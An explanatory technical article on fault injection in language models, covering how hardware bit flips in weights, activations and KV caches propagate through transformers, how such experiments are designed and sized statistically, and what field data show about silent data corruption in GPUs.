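# Fault injection in neural networks and the path from internal errors to unsafe actions

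## How engineers trace a fault to a failure

Engineers use fault injection to test computer systems by deliberately introducing a fault and recording what happens. They developed it for machines that have to keep working when a part breaks, such as flight computers and railway signalling. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, chiefly to large language models, which write chatbots' text and increasingly operate other software. They want to know which small internal errors fade away and which lead to a wrong answer or a harmful act.

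In an invented example, a company pays its suppliers through an agent, meaning a language model connected to software tools, and receives an invoice for $1,200. While the model is computing the amount for the payment order, a high-energy particle hits the graphics processor (GPU) and flips one bit, a stored binary digit, from 0 to 1. The bit helps set the scale of an activation, one of the many intermediate values that the network computes, so the activation becomes 1.2 instead of 0.3. Later layers of the network use the wrong value, which slightly changes the scores for the next piece of text. "7" now scores higher than "1", and the payment order reads $7,200. The payment software confirms that the account holds enough money and sends the payment without a crash or warning.

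The terms for such a chain come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with whether people can justifiably rely on a computer. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. For the payment system as a whole, the particle strike is the fault, the wrong activation is an error and the transfer of $7,200 is the failure.

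The same terms apply at each level inside the system, because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it.

| Component | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU arithmetic unit | A particle strikes the chip | One bit of a result has the wrong value | The unit delivers 1.2 instead of 0.3 |
| Language model | The unit delivers 1.2 instead of 0.3 | Activations in later layers are wrong | The model writes "7" instead of "1" |
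| Agent | The model writes "7" instead of "1" | The payment order holds the wrong amount | The agent sends $7,200 |

The table could go on, since the agent's failure is in turn a fault for the company's accounts. Engineers follow errors between the modules of ordinary software in much the same way. The table could also start earlier, because "adjudged" means that somebody has to decide where the search for causes stops. An investigator might blame the missing shielding rather than the particle. Avižienis and colleagues would call the missing shielding a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets an external fault do harm.

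Many errors never affect the system's external behavior, which engineers call masking. Whether an error is masked depends partly on the system's structure, especially its redundancy. Some redundancy is deliberate, such as a second copy that checks the first, and some is accidental, since it is hard to build a complex system without any. Masking also depends on what the system does next, because it may never use the wrong value or may overwrite it. If "1" had led "7" by a wide margin in the model's scores, the same bit flip would not have changed the payment.

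### Injecting faults and comparing runs

Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer (1997) point out in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* that harmful particle strikes are rare and that the cause of a crash is hard to determine afterwards. Fault injection avoids both problems because the experimenter chooses the fault, its location and often its exact timing, and can repeat the test thousands of times. Engineers use it to find a system's weak points and to measure what share of errors its detection and recovery mechanisms catch.

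What injection cannot supply is the frequency of faults in the field. An experiment estimates the probability of a failure given that a fault has occurred. As long as faults are rare and separate, the failure rate is then

failures per hour = faults per hour × P(failure | fault)

and the first factor has to come from somewhere else, such as records of machines in service. The second factor carries over to real machines only if the injected faults resemble the real ones.

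To see what a fault changed, engineers compare the faulty run with a fault-free run of the same computation, also called a "golden run". Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, did this on a distributed control computer called MARS. They fed the same data to two nodes, injected faults into one of them, and had a third node compare their output messages. With a language model, it is enough to run the same prompt with and without the fault, provided that nothing else differs between the runs. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, therefore turned off the random sampling that chatbots usually use to choose words.

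The comparison sorts runs into three classes. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, define them for language models as follows:

- Masked: the output is the same as in the fault-free run.
- Crash, or "detected unrecoverable error": the program stops.
- Silent data corruption: the program finishes and delivers a wrong result without any warning.

Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the registers of a GPU while it ran six small models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. With one random fault per run, an average of 21.7% of runs ended in a crash or in silent data corruption. With eight faults, 85.6% did. Crashes rose quickly with the number of faults and silent corruptions much more slowly, possibly because a run that would have ended in a wrong answer often crashes first. Silent corruption is more troubling because, unlike a crash, it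 can go unnoticed. The $7,200 payment is an example. Even a very large error may not stop the program. In one run, a single flip turned a value of about 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷, which spread through later calculations and produced a wrong output.

Chai and colleagues count any token (a word or piece of a word) that differs from the fault-free output as silent data corruption, so a harmless synonym counts as much as a wrong amount of money. In dependable computing, the synonym would hardly be a failure. The fault-free output can also be wrong. If the healthy model gets a sum wrong and a bit flip happens to correct it, the run still counts as corrupted. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, instead apply the term to hardware faults that the system's own checks miss, so it refers to the cause more than to the result.

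Fault injection is much older than language models. According to the AMBER project's overview *Fault injection*, hosted on a Wikipedia user page rather than in the encyclopedia itself, engineers were forcing wrong signals onto the contacts of electronic components as early as the 1950s, to compile lists of symptoms for diagnosing broken machines. Later laboratories also exposed chips to heavy ions in a vacuum chamber. The ions flip bits inside the chip, but engineers cannot choose exactly where or when. Software offered more control for less money. In *Software-Implemented Fault Insertion*, Czeck, Siewiorek and Segall (1987) used software to corrupt data on an aviation computer with triplicated processors that vote on their results. Detection times for these faults were unrelated to those for hardware faults, because a hardware fault must first produce an error, while corrupted data can be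 detected immediately. They still judged that the method could emulate hardware injection with less labour. By the time Arlat and colleagues compared injection by heavy ions, pins, electromagnetic interference and software on one machine, the trend was towards software, which is easier to control and repeat. Hsueh and colleagues had already noted a limit that still applies, which is that software cannot inject faults into parts of the hardware it cannot access. Huang and colleagues also inject faults through software, using a tool that alters numbers inside a language model while it runs.

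### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens and pass it through a stack of similar blocks. One of the models that Huang and colleagues mention has 32 blocks. Training fixes a transformer's weights, and the model reuses them for every input, but it computes its activations afresh each time. A wrong weight therefore stays wrong until somebody reloads the model, while a wrong activation lasts only until the computation that used it is over, though its effects may last longer.

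For each token the model carries along a list of numbers, a vector, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream. In a typical design each block reads this vector *h* and adds to it twice:

*h* ← *h* + Attention(Norm(*h*))

*h* ← *h* + MLP(Norm(*h*))

Attention moves information between tokens. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately. It usually expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back. Normalisation (Norm) rescales the vector to a standard size before each of these steps. Because each block adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, a wrong value that one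 block writes there remains in the sum that all later blocks read, unless one of them cancels it.

After the last block, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The program around the model picks a token, either the highest-scoring one or a random one weighted by the scores, and appends it to the text. Then the model runs again to produce the next token. To avoid recomputing them, it stores the keys and values of all tokens so far in GPU memory, in the KV cache, which every later pass reads. So in the payment example, the GPU may be working correctly again an instant after the strike, but the model computes the rest of the order from a text that already contains a "7".

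A model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other output. When a user asks for something the developers have decided it should not provide, training has made a reply such as "I can't help with that" the most likely continuation. Many products put filters around the model, but the transformer itself has no separate part that blocks requests, so anything that shifts the logits can in principle change whether the model refuses. The change is a failure if it leads the model to answer a dangerous request or refuse a harmless one. People will disagree about cases in between, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures in computer systems of any kind "can be subjective and disputable".

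### Three senses of "internal error"

"Internal error" can mean three things in a language model, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

- A hardware corruption is a wrong value that a physical fault has produced, like the 1.2 in the payment example.
- An experimenter's disturbance is a change that somebody makes to the model's values on purpose. It may imitate a hardware corruption, as a software bit flip does, or be something no broken chip would produce, such as a chosen vector added to the activations of a whole layer.
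- A mistaken belief or inference is an error that a healthy model forms by itself on healthy hardware. The agent might misread an ambiguous e-mail and conclude that the supplier is owed $7,200. Every multiplication along the way is correct.

How well software bit flips imitate hardware corruption depends on how accurately the experimenter has modeled the hardware. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during training, acknowledges this limitation in its own injections, which rely on models of hardware defects. Engineers can narrow the gap between simulated and real faults by injecting faults closer to the hardware or by checking the simulations against physical tests.

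In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, a particle strike is a physical fault, whereas a mistaken belief would go back to a development fault, such as something wrong in the training data, or to an interaction fault, such as a misleading message from outside. Comparing two identical copies of a system can reveal a particle strike, because the strike hits only one of them. This does not work for a design fault that appears reliably under the same conditions, so Avižienis and colleagues call for separately designed versions. A mistaken belief resembles such a design fault, because the same model run again on the same e-mail, without randomness, will reach the same wrong conclusion. The usual comparison with a fault-free run cannot reveal the mistaken belief either, because the belief is already present in that run.

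The effect of an error also depends on how the rest of the network responds to it. A bit flip changes one number regardless of what that number represents. A belief that the model has formed is more likely a pattern across many activations, the kind of pattern that training has fitted the later layers to use. Those layers might well mask the bit flip but act on the belief. If so, a high masking rate in an injection experiment would give no reassurance about mistaken beliefs.

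The evidence from fault injection concerns hardware corruptions and changes made by experimenters. Applying it to a model's mistaken beliefs requires an argument that later layers respond to the injected change as they would to the belief. That argument looks hard to make for a random bit flip. It is somewhat easier when the experimenter copies activations from one healthy run into another, because the model produced those values itself.

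## How a fault-injection experiment on a language model is set up

Anyone who injects faults into a language model has to choose what to corrupt, how many bits to flip, where and when to flip them, and which fault-free run to compare the result with. Researchers make these choices differently, so failure rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

### What to corrupt, where and for how long

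Experimenters imitate a computation fault, which occurs in arithmetic hardware, by changing an activation just after the model computes it. They imitate a memory fault, which occurs in storage, by changing a weight or a KV cache value.

Experimenters must also choose how long a memory fault lasts. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, flipped two bits of a weight before the model began an answer and flipped them back afterwards. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, left the corrupted weight in place while an agent worked through a whole task, so every call to the model used it. Both groups injected one fault per run. Sun and colleagues argue that another fault during an answer is very unlikely because an answer takes seconds at most.

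A model with 8 billion weights stored as 16-bit numbers has 128 billion bits that could flip, and about 960 billion ways to flip two bits in the same weight. That is too many to test, so experimenters choose fault locations at random. Sun and colleagues sampled only from the large matrix multiplications inside the blocks, which make up about 94% of the computation in one of their models. If an experimenter first picks a component and then a number inside it, a small component receives as many faults as a large one, although a stray particle would hit the large one more often.

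Altenbernd and colleagues, who studied training, gave the faulty run and the fault-free baseline the same random seed so that chance would not affect the comparison. When no fault was injected, the two trained models had identical weights. Rubey and colleagues repeated both kinds of run, with 8 to 13 fault-free runs and 15 to 25 faulty runs for each of 218 tasks, or 6,814 runs in all. They compared two sets of outcomes rather than two outputs, and they concede that separating a fault's effect from ordinary variation needs more rigorous statistics.

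For multiple-choice and maths questions, Sun and colleagues compare the model's answer with the correct answer, not with the fault-free output. A question that the healthy model already gets wrong can therefore count as silent data corruption. To allow for differences between healthy scores, they report a ratio:

normalised performance = score with faults / score without faults

A value of 0.95 means that the faults cost the model 5% of its healthy score.

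### Why memory experiments often flip two bits

Data-centre GPUs usually protect their memory with an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores a few check bits along with the data. In a small textbook version, a word has four data bits, *a* to *d*, and three check bits, X, Y and Z. X makes the number of 1s among *a*, *b*, *d* and X even. Y does the same for *a*, *c* and *d*, and Z for *b*, *c* and *d*. If *b* flips, the X and Z checks fail and the Y check passes. Only *b* is covered by X and Z but not Y, so the hardware can identify it as the flipped bit and flip it back.

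If *a* and *b* both flip, the two changes cancel out in X, which still passes, while Y and Z fail as they would if only *c* had flipped. Practical codes therefore add a check over the whole word. This check fails after one flip but passes after two, so the hardware can detect that two bits are wrong, though not which two. Three flips make it fail again, and the hardware may then treat them as a single flip. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, codes that correct one wrong bit and detect two are the most common type. They do not protect against errors that arise during a calculation.

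ECC would usually correct a single flipped bit in a weight before the model read it, so Sun and colleagues and Rubey and colleagues flip two bits in the same weight. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rely on ECC to handle memory errors and inject only computation errors. Huang and colleagues flip one bit by default, partly because some GPUs and on-chip memories lack full ECC and partly because one bit is the smallest possible disturbance.

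In a separate test, Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in one weight of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Averaged over 13 benchmarks, accuracy was 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two, a reduction they describe as slight. But the model's fault-free scores average about 65.5%, so the second flip more than doubled the loss, from about 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points.

The argument for two bits leaves out that the common code detects two flipped bits, even though it cannot repair them. NVIDIA lists single-bit correction among the features of its recent data-centre GPUs, together with "error-containment" for errors that the code cannot correct. A two-bit error in memory should therefore normally trigger an error report, whereas in the experiments the model keeps running with the wrong weight. It seems better to read these experiments as showing the effects of a corrupted weight that has got past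 the protection, which is possible. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, which draws on neutron-beam tests, describes multi-bit errors as a worsening problem and proposes codes that would cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with the common one.

### LLMFI, a working example

Huang and colleagues built their tool, LLMFI, on PyTorch and Hugging Face Transformers, two widely used software libraries for running models. A configuration file specifies each trial, and three components carry it out:

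- The injector makes the change. For a computation fault, it waits until part of the network has produced its activations and flips a bit in one of them before the next part reads it. For a memory fault, it flips a bit in a weight just before the model uses it.
- The inspector finds the place. Developers build and name the parts of their models differently, so it first reads the model's structure. It then selects a target inside a whole block, a layer such as attention, or a single matrix.
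- The scheduler sets the time. The fault can occur during prefill, when the model reads the prompt and fills the KV cache, during the computation of the first output token, or at any step of the decode loop that produces the remaining tokens.

Most software treats prefill and the first token as one step. Huang and colleagues separated them because a fault during prefill mainly damages the stored context, while a fault in the first-token stage directly affects the start of the answer. They also extended LLMFI to flip bits in the KV cache.

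LLMFI always picks the token with the highest score, which makes runs repeatable but somewhat less realistic. Suppose a fault raised the probability of a dangerous reply from 1% to 20%. If a refusal still had the highest score, LLMFI would record no change, although a chatbot that samples its tokens would now give the dangerous reply one time in five.

The main experiment covered three open-weight models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and 13 sets of test questions. For each model, task, stage and type of fault, Huang and colleagues injected ten faults per input, one per run, at random locations. The work took about 3,000 hours on NVIDIA A100 GPUs. LLMFI added only 10 to 15% to the running time. On one benchmark, a prompt took roughly 870 to 920 milliseconds with LLMFI and 780 to 840 without it.

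They measured the damage as lost accuracy, which works only if the fault-free model is good at the task. On XCOPA, a two-choice test in several languages, the three fault-free models averaged about 56%. Faults made little difference there because the models were already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Software, instructions or circuits

LLMFI works at the algorithm level, changing weights and activations without modeling the underlying hardware. Chai and colleagues compare this approach with injection at two lower levels.

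| Level | What the experimenter changes | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Weights and activations | Can approach that of a normal run | Leaves out GPU-specific errors, such as wrong memory addresses |
| GPU instruction | Registers, while a real GPU runs the model | Slower, but practical for small models | Covers only what instructions can reach |
| Circuit or micro-architecture | Registers and components in a simulated chip | Can be orders of magnitude slower than a GPU | Needs design details that are usually not public for current GPUs |

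Altenbernd and colleagues also injected faults at the instruction level. They considered circuit simulation too slow for training and thought that faults injected by ordinary software do not spread realistically. Their tool flips bits in a register just before a matrix-multiplication instruction and restores the register right afterwards, so the fault corrupts only that calculation.

Experimenters can also use hardware that is already broken, in which case the faults are real but the experimenters cannot choose them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compared training on machines that a cloud platform had taken out of production with training on healthy machines.

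Chai and colleagues ran their own experiments on one A100 with NVBitFI, a tool that intercepts instructions while they run on a real GPU. NVBitFI records which instructions the model executes, selects where to inject faults and flips bits in the registers there. The six models were two sizes each of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3. The experiments took about 2,050 GPU hours in total.

To find out why runs crash, the researchers injected 3,000 faults into each model and read the system logs. More than 90% of the crashes came from illegal memory accesses, which happen when a bit flip changes an address and the program tries to read or write memory it isn't allowed to use. An algorithm-level tool would miss nearly all of these crashes because it alters only the numbers the network works with.

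They also traced 200 silent corruptions through the GPU's machine code. The error began in a number in 178 of them and in an address in the other 22, where, for example, the GPU wrote a correct number to the wrong place. Changing weights and activations can therefore imitate most silent corruptions, but perhaps not those that began in an address.

Faults in integer instructions mainly caused crashes, because GPUs use integers to calculate memory addresses. Faults in floating-point instructions, which do most of the network's arithmetic, accounted for 59% of silent corruptions. In a test with 500 injections per bit position, flips in bit 30 of a register caused silent corruption in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits. Bit 30 is the top bit of the exponent in a 32-bit floating-point number, so flipping it makes the number vastly larger or smaller.

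For another measure, Chai and colleagues counted only faults that had changed the result of some part of the network:

vulnerability = wrong model outputs / wrong results from that part

The layer that produces the logits reached more than 0.18 in the smallest Qwen3 model, while normalisation generally stayed below 0.02. The 0.18 is not comparable with the 21.7% of single-fault runs that ended in a crash or silent corruption, because the total used for that percentage includes runs in which the fault changed nothing.

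The extra realism limited the range of inputs Chai and colleagues could test. Summarising a single text took trillions of instructions, so they used single examples rather than whole datasets. They also assumed that no fault hit the KV cache. They report that faults damaged summaries more than answers to school maths problems, but with so few inputs, the difference might be due to the particular texts as much as the tasks.

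### How many injections are enough

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all possible faults would lead to a failure. To estimate *p* to within a margin *e*, an experimenter needs about

*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

injections, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a failure rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point,

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many injections, or about 7,300. The formula does not include the number of possible faults, so a few thousand random injections can give a useful estimate for a model with 128 billion bits.

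The formula assumes that the injections are independent, but injections that share an input are not. In multiple-choice tasks, Sun and colleagues used subsets of 100 questions and made 1,000 injections per question. Those 100,000 runs give a very precise average for the 100 questions but a less precise one for questions in general. With *m* injections per input and a correlation *r* between their results, the required number of injections is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 10 injections per input, as in LLMFI's main experiment, and a hypothetical *r* of 0.1, the required number would rise from 1,825 to about 3,470.

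If an experiment produces no failures, the true failure rate *p* may still be above zero. The chance that *n* independent injections all end harmlessly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 runs without a failure still allow a true rate of about 0.1%. That may be good enough if the failures are misspelled words, but one unsafe action per thousand faults could be far too many for an agent that can send money or delete files. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without an unsafe action.

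The time that takes depends heavily on the level of injection. Sun and colleagues made more than 13 million algorithm-level injections in roughly 4,800 GPU hours, or about 1.3 seconds each. At that rate, 3 million would take 1,100 GPU hours. In one experiment, Chai and colleagues made 5,000 injections into each of six models in about 250 hours, or 30 seconds each, even though their models were smaller. At that rate, 3 million would take 25,000 hours. Testing agents takes even longer, because one task can involve many calls to the model and somebody has to decide whether each action was safe. Rubey and colleagues made at most 25 faulty runs per task. Even if all 25 runs of a task were harmless, its failure rate could still be as high as about 11%, so their results are informative mainly when pooled across tasks.

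Agents sometimes act unsafely even without faults, so the experimenter may need to show that faults make unsafe actions more common. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 2,300 runs with faults and 2,300 without. Experimenters can save some effort by injecting faults more often where failures are likely, such as in the top exponent bit, but they then have to weight the results by how often real faults occur there, which requires data from real machines.

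### How often real hardware corrupts data

Fault injection gives only the probability that a fault causes harm. Estimating risk also requires the rate at which faults occur, and a few large operators have published figures for this.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports on a detector that ByteDance ran while training language models. The detector uses checksums to test matrix multiplications and compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice. In 35 million GPU hours, it found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU hours. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible training failure. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, by which time ByteDance had removed many of the faulty GPUs.

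Altenbernd and colleagues collected figures from other companies, which are roughly similar. Google saw disruptions from silent corruption every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models, and Meta counted six incidents in a 54-day run on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one per 3.5 million GPU hours. Meta (2025) also reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers traditionally worried about. Meta does not give the period for this figure, so we cannot convert it to an hourly rate.

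All of these counts are probably too low. ByteDance's detector skips some operations and checks others only occasionally. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, and Lei and colleagues say they cannot rule out more. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests found only two of eight machines that had already corrupted data, although these were hard cases that had passed ByteDance's screening before going into service.

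The faults that operators find also differ from the ones that researchers usually inject. Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected could recur on the same GPU, which points to defective hardware rather than passing particles. Seven of the eight faulty machines made errors in computation and one in memory. In the memory case, a single bit changed between when the GPU stored a number and when it read the number back. ECC should have repaired this error but did not. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also studied ByteDance's machines, reports that ECC-protected memory was not a source of silent corruption there, so this case may be an exception.

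Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. When they repeated the computation that had triggered the alarm, some GPUs got it wrong every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Some failed only on certain operations or ranges of input values. One GPU's errors were smaller than a thousandth, while another's were in the thousands. An experiment with one random bit flip per answer could therefore understate the harm from a GPU that corrupts many calculations in the same conversation, and overstate it for a GPU whose errors are tiny.

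A single fault rate can mislead because errors can come in bursts. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) reports bursts on all three of the computer clusters it covers, and recommends looking at the whole distribution of times between errors rather than the average.

The estimated number of unsafe actions depends heavily on what counts as a fault. At ByteDance's rate, an operator running 100,000 GPUs would have about 450 incidents a year. If each incident counted as one fault and 0.1% of faults led to an unsafe action, the highest rate consistent with 3,000 harmless injections, there would be about one unsafe action every two years. But an injected fault is usually one corrupted calculation, whereas an incident is the detection of a GPU that may have corrupted many. If each incident involved 1,000 corrupted calculations, each with the same 0.1% chance of leading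 to an unsafe action, there would be about 450 unsafe actions a year. The published figures do not include the number of corrupted calculations per incident. They also come mostly from training, so the rate could be different for GPUs that answer users' requests.

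## How an error spreads or fades within one pass through the model

A flipped bit can change a number by less than a thousandth of its value or turn it into one of the largest numbers the computer can represent, depending on which bit flips. The size of the change largely determines whether later layers absorb the error.

### How much one bit changes a number

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits called the exponent holds the power of two, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, hold the digits:

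value = ±(1 + mantissa) × 2ᵉ⁻ᵇ

Here *e* is the stored exponent and *b* is a constant that makes negative powers possible. In the 16-bit format float16, *b* is 15. The number 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and 0.5 becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The format bfloat16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for the exponent, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

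| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest number | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit | 0.5 after a flip of the lowest mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.5039 |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.50000006 |

Even flipping the top mantissa bit only changes 0.5 to 0.75, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.5. In the payment example, the activation went from 0.3 to 1.2, which requires flipping the second-lowest exponent bit.

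The direction of the flip matters too. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, and flipping it to 1 multiplies most such numbers by 65,536 in float16. In larger numbers the bit is 1, and flipping it to 0 shrinks the number to a tiny fraction of its value, so the error is no bigger than the original number.

In numbers from 1 up to 2, the flip fills the exponent with 1s, a pattern that the format reserves for infinity and for "not a number" (NaN), the result of undefined operations such as 0/0. Yang's *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models* gives a float16 example in which the same flip turns 0.0167 into 1,096 and 1.586 into NaN. Almost any calculation that includes a NaN produces another NaN, so the error spreads wherever the model uses that value.

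### Measuring the error against its surroundings

An error of 10 is enormous among activations of about 0.1 and trivial among activations in the thousands. A convenient measure is the relative change of the whole tensor, meaning the vector or matrix that contains the wrong number:

R = ‖x_fault − x_clean‖ / ‖x_clean‖

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squares. Take the vector (0.5, −1, 2, 1), whose length is √6.25 = 2.5. Several different single flips in float16 give very different values of R:

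| Change | Size of the error | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 becomes 0.75 (top mantissa bit) | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 becomes −0.5 (sign bit) | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 becomes 0 (top exponent bit, from 1 to 0) | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 becomes 32,768 (top exponent bit, from 0 to 1) | 32,767.5 | 13,107 |

R measures the size of an error, not its effect on the output. Doubling all four numbers would give an R of 1, but the next normalisation would remove the change completely. A much smaller error could change the output if it pushed the vector in the direction that separates "7" from "1" in the model's scores.

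### Normalisation limits an error and spreads it

A common form of normalisation divides each number by the root mean square of the whole vector, then multiplies it by a trained weight, which this example omits. The root mean square of (0.5, −1, 2, 1) is 1.25, so the result is (0.4, −0.8, 1.6, 0.8). If an error changes 0.5 to 32,768, the root mean square is about 16,384 and the result is roughly (2, −0.00006, 0.00012, 0.00006). R falls from 13,107 to about 1.3. It can't exceed 2 after normalisation, because the correct and corrupted vectors then have the same length. But the other three numbers are now close to zero, so the next layer receives almost nothing except the error.

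Normalisation barely changes R when the error is small. With 0.75 in place of 0.5, R is 0.1 before normalisation and 0.096 after it. Real vectors also contain many more numbers. In Phi, the smallest of Huang and colleagues' three models, each token's vector has 3,072 numbers, so one number has to be about 55 times the typical size for normalisation to shrink the others by 30%.

Normalisation can mask an error or spread it, because it limits the length of the faulty vector but lets one extreme value dominate the rest. Sun and colleagues show an example in which it masks an error in an activation, and Chai and colleagues think it is one reason why sign flips rarely matter. Xie and colleagues found that the most sensitive parts of two models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B, were those just before a normalisation. When they put a single error into the vector entering the normalisation, it distorted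 the statistics used for rescaling and drastically changed the other numbers. Normalisation also doesn't stop a NaN, which makes the root mean square NaN and with it the whole vector.

### Rows, columns and attention

When a model processes a prompt, it stacks the tokens' vectors into a matrix with one row per token, and most of its work is multiplying such matrices by matrices of weights. An error in one activation affects one row. The next multiplication mixes the numbers within that row, so the error spreads across the token's vector but not to other tokens. An error in a weight affects one column, because the model uses the same weight for every token, and the next multiplication spreads the error to the entire matrix.

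Sun and colleagues traced a weight error and an activation error from the same position in one layer of the tenth block. The weight error spread to a column and then to the whole next matrix. The activation error spread to one row, and the following normalisation masked it. They think this difference in spread is why weight faults do more damage. On a set of school maths problems, weight faults turned up to 13.28% of outputs into repeated or meaningless text, compared with about 1% for activation faults. But a weight fault also stays in place for the rest of the answer, so the pattern within one pass is not the only difference.

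The size of a weight error's effect depends on the activation that the model multiplies by it:

change in output = activation × change in weight

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) shows how widely the effects of random bit flips can vary. In OPT-125M, a small model with 8-bit weights, one activation had a magnitude of about 6 while its neighbours stayed within about 0.2. An error in a weight multiplied by that activation therefore had at least 30 times the effect of the same error in a weight multiplied by a neighbour. In 100 trials with random flips throughout the weights, most left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, close to normal. Five pushed it above 100, and the worst reached 6,442, so an average over all the trials would represent neither the usual outcome nor the worst ones. The worst trials that the researchers traced all involved the large activation.

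Activation errors move between tokens only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. A wrong query or key changes the scores that determine how much attention each token receives. The softmax function turns those scores into proportions that add up to 1, so even a wildly wrong score can only make the model mix correct values in the wrong proportions. The exception is a NaN score, which makes every proportion NaN. Softmax does not limit errors in the values themselves. An error of 32,768 in a value that receives 1% of the attention still adds about 328 to the result.

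### The multilayer perceptron and the residual stream

The multilayer perceptron applies a nonlinear function between its widening and narrowing steps. Most recent models use SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into approximately zero. If a bit flip turns −0.5 into −32,768, SiLU outputs 0 instead of −0.19, so an error of more than 32,000 shrinks to 0.19. The error stays nearly full size if a flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

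Normalisation rescales the copy of the residual stream that goes into attention or the perceptron, and leaves the stream itself unchanged. So if a block writes an extreme value into the stream, that value dominates every later normalisation, including the last one before the logits, unless a later block happens to cancel it.

A moderate error can fade as later blocks add their own contributions. Suppose an error of length 1 enters a stream of length 10, so R is 0.1. If the stream grows to length 40 by the last block and the error doesn't affect what later blocks add, R falls to 0.025. But each block computes its contribution from the faulty stream, so the error does affect later contributions. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026), a theoretical analysis of bit flips in stored parameters, distinguishes networks in which errors shrink from layer to layer, add up roughly in proportion to depth,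 or grow. Small differences per block are enough to separate these cases. If each of 30 blocks multiplied R by 0.9, about 4% of it would remain at the end, while a factor of 1.1 would make it about 17 times larger. *BitFlipScope* (2025) uses the residual connections to search for damaged weights. It scales each block's contribution slightly up and down and looks for blocks where this changes the model's loss abnormally.

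An error can still be masked at the last step, when the program picks a token. If the program always picks the token with the highest score, an error that only narrows that token's lead does not change the choice.

### Which bits and number formats do most damage

Huang and colleagues flipped chosen bits in float16 activations while the model read the prompt. They number the bits from 0 to 15, so bit 14 is the top exponent bit. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, flips in bit 14 reduced Phi's accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%.

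The reported accuracies for the other bits range from 80.46% to 92.89%. The upper figure is very unlikely to be right and is best ignored, since random damage should not raise a model's score by nine points. Another result from the same paper suggests that the other bits matter little. Flips at random positions in the same stage lower Phi's score by 1.29 points on average. Flipping bit 14, one of the 16 positions, lowers it by 21.21 points, so that bit alone would contribute 21.21 / 16, or about 1.33 points, enough to account for the entire average loss.

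The layout of the exponent explains why its top bit stands out. The exponent of 0.5 in float16 is 01110, so three of the other four bits are already 1. Flipping one of those makes the number smaller, and flipping the last bit only doubles it. Chai and colleagues found a similar pattern in 32-bit registers, where flips in bits 16 to 28 caused silent corruption in only 0.3 to 1.15% of runs, even though some of these bits belong to the exponent.

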